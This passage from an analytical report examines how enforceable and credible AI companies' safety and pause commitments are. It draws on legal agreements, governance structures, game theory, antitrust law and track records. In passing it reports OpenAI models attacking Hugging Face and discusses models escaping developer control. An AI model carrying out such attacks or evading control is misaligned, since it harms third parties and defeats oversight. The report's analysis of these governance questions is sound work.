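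A more basic problem with using securities law to enforce safety promises is that it compensates investors only for money they lost, usually because the share price fell when the truth came out. If Anthropic dropped a costly safety promise and its shares rose, investors would have no loss to claim, however much the decision endangered everyone else.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

In October 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used that leverage to obtain written commitments, recorded in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI agreed that a San Francisco court could settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. These terms make the agreement much firmer than a safety framework.

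Its most important terms for oversight let the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation require safeguards and even stop a model's release, including when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make safety decisions. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

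The memorandum also has gaps. It sets no fine for a breach. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it makes a material change to the committee's authority, but the text doesn't expressly require his approval. Members of the public who think OpenAI has broken the agreement have to persuade him to act. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 civic groups, has asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project.

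Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers that follows OpenAI closely, reviewed 20 of the commitments in September 2026. It could confirm that OpenAI had complied with only five, including keeping its headquarters in California and publishing its charter. It presumed compliance with another eight because the evidence was not public. It considered three potentially breached and one partly met, and left the remaining three open.

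One of the open items was the foundation's extra director, and Paul Christiano then filled that post on time. *OpenAI Report Card* pointed out that nine directors still sat on both boards. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined in July 2026, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

This overlap makes the foundation a weaker enforcer. A director who has approved a release schedule for the business may later have to decide for the foundation whether to interrupt it. The agreement tries to address this by requiring training on directors' duties and by keeping the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the business's board. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff.

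However, the committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its questions had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than the fact that the committee has the power, but outsiders don't know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted, so they can't tell how much OpenAI lost because of the committee's decisions.

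It is also unclear what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier and continued testing. Not For Private Gain treats this as a sign that the company may not have put its mission first in safety decisions. That is possible, but the staff could also have misjudged the danger without thinking about profit. The memorandum's rule about directors' motives would be hard to enforce in either case. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation. The company has given no known public reply to the report card.

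### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Companies can also set up an internal body to enforce their promises. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October 2026 filing, the trust elects a majority of the board. It could therefore replace directors who broke a safety promise, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive.

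Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't block a model's release on its own. In 2023 Anthropic said that the trust would receive notice of certain major actions, but not that it could veto them. Its main power is to appoint directors, which takes time. If the trustees objected to a release planned for next week, they would probably have to persuade the existing directors to stop it.

The trust's strength depends as much on who can change it as on what it can do. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. The company wanted a way out if the experiment went badly, which is reasonable for an untested structure, but the people with most to lose from a costly safety decision might therefore be able to remove the body that made it. The 2026 filing gave a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of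 the vote on almost everything except the trust's directors. The trust's power has no end date but can still be amended, so outsiders need to know whether the founders' votes count towards an amendment.

Enforcement of the trust's own duties also stays inside the company. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders could go to court over the trust agreement, but a member of the public harmed by a broken promise could not. In 2026, the trust's existence did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, though the trustees may have agreed with the change. There is no publicly known case of the trustees forcing Anthropic to keep a promise that its management wanted to drop.

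In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal authority to dismiss the CEO, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had not dismissed him for breaking a specific safety promise, so the case isn't a direct test of enforcement, but it shows that an internal enforcer's legal authority is of little use if staff and investors can ruin the company in response.

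### Whether customers, staff and voters punish a broken promise

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for what leaders lose when they make a public threat or promise and then back down. Fearon's idea that leaders can tie their own hands depends on these costs. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) tested whether these costs exist by telling American adults about a foreign invasion. Some were told that the president stayed out from the start, and others that he threatened to intervene and then didn't. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, although the invaded country received no help in either case.

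Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, found that a president who backed down could greatly reduce the damage by explaining that new information had changed his mind. This is troubling for AI promises because a company can nearly always point to new information, such as a better test, an unexpected capability or a rival's release, and it will often be right that the facts have changed. Snyder and Borghard (2011) studied historical crises and concluded that the public cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier statement.

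The public has no power over a company comparable to voting out a president, but customers can leave, staff can resign and voters can press for laws. Research on financial misconduct suggests they are likely to act when a company has harmed its customers or investors. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined British companies' share prices when regulators announced penalties. The reputational loss averaged nearly nine times the fine for misconduct that had harmed customers or investors, but there was no such loss when it had harmed other people.

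Most promises about frontier AI protect people who aren't the company's customers, for example from a cyberattack or an engineered disease. A customer who uses a chatbot to write software gains little if its developer lets inspectors in. The British study is therefore a reason to doubt that the market will punish a broken oversight promise before a disaster, though it covered other kinds of misconduct and can't show how AI customers would react.

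Staff may be better able to enforce these promises, because companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, who read these documents closely. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. Within days the company said it would release them from the agreements. But that policy threatened employees' own money, and they may not respond as strongly to a broken promise about oversight. Staff can also use their bargaining power against oversight, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 to bring back a chief executive the board had dismissed. Employees who hold shares may want the company to keep its promises but also to beat its competitors.

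### What happened when the chemical industry policed itself

In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which became mandatory for its members in 1989. Members promised to meet codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. For years the association required no outside checks, and it expelled nobody for failing to comply.

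King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using government data on toxic emissions from roughly 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They accounted for each plant's size and line of business. Members tended to start out dirtier than other companies in the same business. Both groups reduced their pollution, but members improved more slowly.

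Companies may have been able to enjoy the good name of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme without doing the work. Members may also have differed from non-members in ways that the data didn't capture. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants between 1988 and 2001. They found that joining raised toxic air pollution by about 16% on average relative to those plants. The industry association later made independent certification compulsory. By then, the programme had shown that an industry can maintain a shared promise for more than a decade without improving the conduct it covers.

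Self-regulation works under some conditions. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to finding and preventing others. Short and Toffel asked which of these went on to improve.

Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were also less likely to improve. A promise made during an investigation therefore deserves extra caution. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, OpenAI wrote to Newsom in favour of shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, while its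 own reforms remained voluntary.

Air pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, and the Environmental Protection Agency had inspected plants for decades before it began accepting such commitments. California has much less ability to check companies' claims. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but gives the state no power to send inspectors to check them.

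## Conditions: promises that depend on rivals or governments acting first

Much of what AI companies have said about slowing down depends on rivals or governments acting first or at the same time. Until they do, a company can't break its promise, and no court or regulator can enforce it. Such conditions are often reasonable, because a company that stopped while its rivals kept going might lose customers and researchers without making anyone safer. But a company that never intends to slow down can make the same promise if it expects the condition won't be met.

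AI companies have attached four main conditions to a slowdown: that rivals slow down too, that governments act, that outsiders can verify what everyone is doing, and that the law lets competitors cooperate. For each condition, the table shows who decides whether it holds, whether it can hold, and how a company could help bring it about.

| Condition | Who decides whether it holds | Can it hold? | What a sincere company could do |
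|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals slow down too | Usually the company itself | Yes, if the pledge names a few rivals; hardly ever, if it covers every developer | Publish terms that rivals can sign |
| A government acts | Anyone who can read a law or a treaty | Yes, though the government may be waiting for another one | Support a particular bill |
| Outsiders can verify a slowdown | Nobody, until the parties agree on an inspector | Only partly with today's methods | Pay for research and host trial inspections |
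| The law permits cooperation | Regulators and courts | Yes | Ask the regulator for its view |

A company whose promise depends on its own government acting can also end up waiting for a foreign government. By September 2026, AI companies were asking the US government to help slow the race, but a Treasury official answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

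Companies and their staff have done some work on verification. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not commit their employers to slowing down.

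### Two games between rival companies

Whether a company would keep a conditional promise depends on what it would gain by breaking it after its rival had slowed down. Two standard games from game theory illustrate this. In each, two AI companies choose whether to slow down or race. The scores are invented, and each company prefers a higher score for itself.

| What happens | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
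|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 each | 3 each |
| A company slows down alone | 0 | 0 |
| A company races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the assurance game, each company would most like both to slow down, perhaps because its managers think that racing could end in a disaster for the winner too. A company that knew its rival would slow down would do the same, since 4 is better than 3. The difficulty is that it doesn't know. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing pays only if

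4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* > 2/3

If the chance is 60%, slowing down is worth 2.4 on average and racing is worth 2.6. Both companies may therefore race even though both would rather not.

More rivals make this harder. Suppose a company has four rivals that decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the slowdown by racing. Each must then be more than 90% likely to slow down, because at 90% each, the chance that all four do is only about 66%. If a pledge depends on every developer in the world, the company must be nearly certain that each of them will slow down.

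A short trial makes a joint slowdown easier to start. A company that slows down alone might score 1 instead of 0 if it can quickly notice and resume work. The condition becomes 4*p* + (1 − *p*) > 2 + *p*, which holds when *p* is above 1/2. Companies that want a joint slowdown could therefore begin with a pause of a few weeks.

A statement of willingness does little to raise *p*, because it isn't self-signalling. Even a company that plans to race wants its rival to slow down, since the company then scores 3 instead of 2.

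In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. A promise to slow down if the rival does has no credibility by itself in this game, because the company would gain by breaking it as soon as the rival had slowed down. Both companies therefore race and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by slowing down.

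Detection can change this. Suppose both companies agree to slow down, and both go back to racing if one catches the other cheating. A cheat who escapes detection scores 4, and one who is caught scores 1. If *d* is the chance of being caught, slowing down is stable only if

4(1 − *d*) + *d* ≤ 3, which gives *d* ≥ 1/3

That figure is encouragingly low, but it assumes the cheat is caught before gaining anything. If a company can race secretly for half the period before its rival finds out, it scores about 2.5 even when caught, and the chance of detection has to be at least 2/3 to deter it. If it can race secretly for more than two-thirds of the period, even certain detection won't deter it. Inspectors who arrive after a secret training run has finished may be too late.

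Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but not everyone inside the companies describes it that way. It quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate". Someone who believes that is playing the assurance game. Anthropic has written that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", which sounds more like the prisoner's dilemma. One company may also see an assurance game where its rival sees a prisoner's dilemma. In that case only the rival needs watching, but outsiders can't easily tell which company is which. Patell and Guest raise a related worry that, if the prize is large enough, an aggressive state may act with restraint for years while it waits until it can take everything.

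A conditional pledge is credible if outsiders can observe the condition, the condition can realistically be met, and the company would then still want to keep its promise or would be penalized for breaking it. Some pledges can never take effect. If two companies each promise to slow down once the other has, both will wait forever, even though both are sincere. A pledge also never takes effect if it depends on inspections that nobody is preparing, or if the company alone judges whether its rivals have done enough and would lose money by admitting that they had.

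A company can avoid the deadlock by setting a date. It might promise to stop training its largest model for 30 days from 1 June if four named rivals sign the same text by 1 May. No company has to stop before the others, and on 2 May anyone can see whether the promise applies.

### What the companies said about a pause in 2026

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to Robert Wright's newsletter, which *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes. He added that he had always hoped companies would collaborate scientifically as human-level AI approached. Chang supplied the condition, which was extremely demanding. Hassabis said what he would recommend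 if it were met, but did not say that Google would stop.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that the world should have the option of slowing down. If there were systems for verifying a slowdown, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. "We expect that we would" is a forecast, which Anthropic could get wrong without breaking its word. The forecast also depends on verification that doesn't exist yet and on what every other leading developer does.

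Anthropic acknowledged that this was far off. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify such agreements, but noted that the methods and the trust had taken decades to build. Anthropic promised to research verification, hold discussions with governments and other companies in the following months, and publish the results.

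On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that OpenAI had long believed in an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects, and that one of its goals should be to let the world take joint action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not say what OpenAI would do before such an organisation existed, or whether it would obey one. The essay also lists an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals and suggests that AI systems might do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki argue that people will need such systems to make AI safe, but they are still planning to speed up OpenAI's own work while hoping that someone else could slow development.

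The Future of Life Institute criticised all three statements in July. It objected that no company had committed to move first, and that the proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. The second objection is hard to answer, because Anthropic had itself written that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and then specified none of them. But the institute's summary makes the statements sound more alike than they were, because it presents each as a pledge that would take effect if companies in several countries stopped together on identical terms. That describes Anthropic's position fairly, but Hassabis was answering a question, and Altman and Pachocki made no pledge that could take effect.

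A few weeks later OpenAI moved first, and its decision did not depend on rivals. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted because its models had attacked Hugging Face and because it had early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

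OpenAI's pause had the three things that the joint proposals lacked, but OpenAI controlled all of them. The trigger was a threshold in its own rules, and Fortune (2026) reported that an internal policy had committed the company to pausing there. The pause on the deployment models ended when OpenAI judged that it had strengthened its test environments and monitoring. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was indeed at the Critical level and was preparing to release it with stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. So a company can pause alone for a short time when it is worried about its own model. No company has tried a long pause for the sake of society, which would hurt it far more.

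### How safety frameworks became conditional

The first safety frameworks also contained conditions, but these concerned the dangers of the company's own models, whatever its rivals did. The clearest example was Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic, quoted by PC Gamer, said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

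The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards are now in the second group, and the policy says of these, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. The table summarises these and adds a fourth, which the appendix does not cover.

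| Situation, as Anthropic judges it | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
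| Strong evidence that one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| At least one careless competitor is level with Anthropic or close behind | Nothing in the appendix requires a delay |

The last situation is the one people worry about most, and it may well be the usual one. The promise in the second row no longer applies if even one competitor is careless, and the promise in the first no longer applies if there is any close competitor. Anthropic has no duty to delay without evidence of which situation it is in, and it admits that it will often lack that evidence and have to use its judgement.

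These rows may already matter. Version 3.0 defines a highly capable model by the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and Anthropic told investors in November that it had reached that threshold. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has the appendix. If the definition hasn't changed, Anthropic's obligation to delay now depends largely on what it believes about its competitors.

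Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act; the political climate had turned against regulation; and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. For the third reason, it cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause indefinitely if a model needed such security. It could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels loosely, and it deserves some credit for openly rejecting that option.

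Rivals are only part of this explanation, but competition dominated the public account. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic changed the rule before any model had forced it to pause, so it never had to choose between stopping and breaking its word. That timing also makes the change troubling, because competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when the promise still demanded little of the company.

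OpenAI added a condition about rivals in April 2025. Its summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to that line. The full *Preparedness Framework* is stricter than the summary's opening words. It requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

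The requirement to announce the change lets outsiders see when OpenAI has relied on the clause. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is weak if the rival has none, since almost any safeguard would meet it. OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would then be the only real limit. Its safety advisers make recommendations, its chief executive or someone he chooses decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

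OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic must delay only if it has evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful. Evidence about rivals is usually poor, and when it is lacking, OpenAI is still bound by its promise but Anthropic has no duty to delay. OpenAI's wording is therefore the stronger of the two on this point, even though its critics were right that it leaves a way out.

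The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies had made their promises depend on what competitors do. This is what one would expect in an assurance game, because each company that adds a condition gives the others reason to think it will race, and so reason to add one too.

### Does stopping alone help the careless?

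Anthropic's policy argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is the best argument for conditional promises. Much of it is plausible, but it rests on several assumptions that may not hold.

It assumes that the company that stops is more careful than the one that overtakes it. Every company can claim to be the more careful one, but they can't all be right. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic was probably the rival best placed to benefit, and the institute's reviewers had graded it slightly higher than OpenAI on safety.

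The argument also applies only to a pause longer than the company's lead. A company four months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for three months and still be ahead. Anthropic accepts this in its appendix, where it promises to delay while it has a significant lead. But companies rarely know how large their lead is, and each has a reason to underestimate it when a delay would be expensive.

Rivals' speed may depend partly on what the leader does. If they are racing because they fear being left behind, a pause by the leader could relieve some of that pressure and make it easier for a government to ask the rest to follow. Anthropic doubts this, writing that a lone pause could happen immediately but would mainly change who was in front. Less than a month after OpenAI announced its pause, Amodei called for slower development and the heads of rival companies endorsed the idea. The attack on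 Hugging Face had alarmed all of them, so it may explain both OpenAI's pause and the support for slowing down, and nobody can tell how much OpenAI's example contributed.

The value of acting alone also depends on the kind of danger. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, one company's refusal to release its own achieves little. But each model that might escape its developer's control adds a separate danger. Suppose a careless rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by escaping, and a careful company's model has a 2% chance. Assuming the two risks are independent, the total risk is nearly 12% if the careful company continues and 10% if it stops. Continuing makes the world safer only if the company's research or example reduces the rival's risk to below about 8%.

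That may be possible, particularly if the rival copies the company's safety methods. But a company relying on the argument should be able to say which rivals have adopted which methods. OpenAI's clause covers AI that can improve itself as well as biological, chemical and cyber threats, without distinguishing between them. But a rival's carelessness is a much better excuse for a company to relax safeguards against misuse than to relax control over its own models.

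### Antitrust law as a condition

Even companies that want to slow down together may fear that antitrust law forbids it. The law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to improve models more slowly resembles that. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

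Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work doesn't need to wait for one. The Associated Press reported both positions in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

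Altman is right about most oversight. A company can admit evaluators, publish its test results or hold back its own model without a rival's agreement, as OpenAI had shown in August. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government even when the result would restrict competition. Amodei's request makes more sense for a joint slowdown, which would require the companies to discuss how fast each may go.

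The lawsuit may be weak. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just that competitors behaved alike. Several chief executives praising the same idea on the same day could have been reacting to the same news. Still, a conditional pledge such as "we will slow down if our rivals do" may carry more legal risk than "we will slow down", even though it is the more cautious promise, because it resembles an invitation to agree.

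This condition is unusual because a government could satisfy it fairly quickly. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to give companies an antitrust defence while they coordinated supplies of medical equipment for the pandemic. On a smaller scale, a company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A company that names antitrust law as its main obstacle should be willing to submit a draft. Most of the antitrust specialists the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

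### The European Union's 30% offer

Governments have made conditional pledges too. In March 2007 the leaders of the European Union promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered a 30% cut if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. They made the offer to encourage a strong agreement at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009.

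The European Union's conditional offer to cut emissions by 30% did not secure binding targets at Copenhagen, where countries listed their own targets instead. The United States offered to cut its emissions to 17% below their 2005 level, which was only about 4% below 1990. In May 2010 the European Commission concluded that the conditions for the 30% cut had clearly not been met.

According to the same Commission paper, the cost of acting alone had fallen, largely because the recession had already reduced emissions. A 30% cut would now cost about €81 billion a year by 2020, only €11 billion more than the Commission had originally estimated for a 20% cut. Ministers from Britain, France and Germany argued for moving to 30% anyway. Poland led the opposition, and the EU kept the lower target. The condition was meant to persuade other countries, but once it had failed, it also gave reluctant members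 a reason to stay at 20%.

The EU put no number on "comparable" or "adequately", and it was the judge of both. The offer was also a small inducement, because the extra ten percentage points came to roughly 1% of the world's emissions, a small benefit compared with the cost of changing American or Chinese energy policy. A pause by a leading AI company would matter more to its rivals, but they would get most of the commercial benefit whether or not they paused in return.

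The unconditional part did better. The EU wrote the 20% target into law in 2009, and by 2019 emissions in its 27 current members were about 24% below the 1990 level, according to the European Environment Agency. They were 31% below in 2020, when the pandemic shut much of the economy. Anthropic's policy similarly includes some measures that the company will take regardless and more ambitious ones that depend on others acting. Unlike the EU's numerical target, which was set in law, Anthropic's minimum is a set of plans that its board can rewrite.

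## Track record: which past promises were kept

The European Union's 20% target is easy to score because it had a number and a date. Few promises by AI companies have both, and sorting them into six outcomes keeps detail that "kept" and "broken" would lose. The table illustrates the six outcomes with an invented company that promised in January to publish the results of outside tests on a new model by 1 June.

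| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Kept | The company published the full results by 1 June |
| Kept late | It published them in September |
| Kept in part | It published on time but left out the tests on biological weapons |
| Broken | It published nothing |
| Withdrawn before it fell due | It announced in April that it would not publish |
| Impossible to judge | It had promised only "appropriate information", and published two pages |

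A promise kept late enough counts as broken, because results are of little use if the company publishes them after a newer model has replaced the one they describe. Some promises can't be judged yet because they aren't due, such as OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power, which runs until July 2027.

### Is it a breach to announce a change in advance?

In April 1852 De la Tour hired a courier, Hochster, to travel with him around Europe from 1 June. On 11 May De la Tour wrote that he had changed his mind. Hochster sued before June, and De la Tour replied that he couldn't have broken a contract that hadn't started. In *Hochster v De la Tour* (1853) the court sided with Hochster, because otherwise he would have had to keep himself free until June for a job that De la Tour had already cancelled.

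De la Tour's letter was better than silence because it let Hochster look for other work, but only Hochster could release De la Tour from his promise. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that promises five years of outside testing and cancels after three. If legislators dropped a bill because of the promise, they have still lost three years, even if the company gave advance notice.

Unlike the courier's contract, most safety frameworks let the company revise them. A company that does so openly has not broken its word, so withdrawn promises should be counted separately from broken ones. Withdrawal still counts against the company, most heavily when the promise was about to become burdensome. Anthropic's promise to pause counts as withdrawn because the company dropped it before any model had triggered a pause.

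### Safety frameworks by February 2025

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 published theirs around the time of the summit, as Wildeford reported from Paris. The table sorts the 16 original companies using METR's (2025) March list of published frameworks and its December update.

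| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Only a draft by March 2025 | xAI |
| No framework by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Nine of the 16 companies kept the promise on time or a few weeks late. The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter standard and found that ten companies, including Meta, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Four more companies joined the commitments later. Two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published no framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

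xAI's draft consisted largely of placeholders, writes Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project. The company published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late. This version barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for programming. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when it acts as an agent. xAI kept the promise to publish a framework late, and unless one accepts its exception for programming models, it broke a promise in that framework within days.

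Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral, quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), defended its safety record by saying that it releases its models openly, so its customers can build in the controls they need. Open release may be a reason to write a different kind of framework, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has written none, since Meta also released its models openly and published one.

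The Seoul deadline required almost nothing new from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because all three had published frameworks before the summit where they made the promise.

### Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on major new models. At an international summit in Seoul, it had also promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought the release violated both commitments.

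The dates below come from *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, TIME, 2025) and *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI.

| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Nothing about safety tests |
| 3 April | That the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests |
| 16 April | A short model card (a document about a model and its tests), with no mention of outside testers |
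| 28 April | 17 pages of detail on the tests, with a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| Late June | A longer technical report |
| 29 August | The names of three outside testers, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had received the model after its release |

Google made the last disclosure to TIME, which was reporting on an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians. The letter, which PauseAI UK organised and published as *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

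Much of the dispute is about whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment. Google's head of product for Gemini said the company used such releases to collect feedback from a limited group and would publish a model card when the model went into full production. But days earlier, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The parliamentarians were right that a model anyone can use has been deployed in any ordinary sense.

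Neither promise set a deadline for the reports, so Google can say that it eventually did what it promised. It is fair to say that it kept both promises late. Google took five months to explain the British institute's role, which it could have done in one sentence. That delay matters more than the 22-day wait for a model card. In April, Google declined to answer when Fortune asked directly about the institute's role.

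Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one on its Deep Research tool and announced that it would publish none for GPT-4.1 because that was "not a frontier model", but it published its GPT-5 report the same day it released the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report by the end of August. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had singled out Google partly because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

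A shorter reporting gap may have occurred in February 2026, when Google released an upgraded version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further tests. A week after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded mode had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, users had the new model for seven days before Google published the relevant report.

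### Early access for Britain's AI institute

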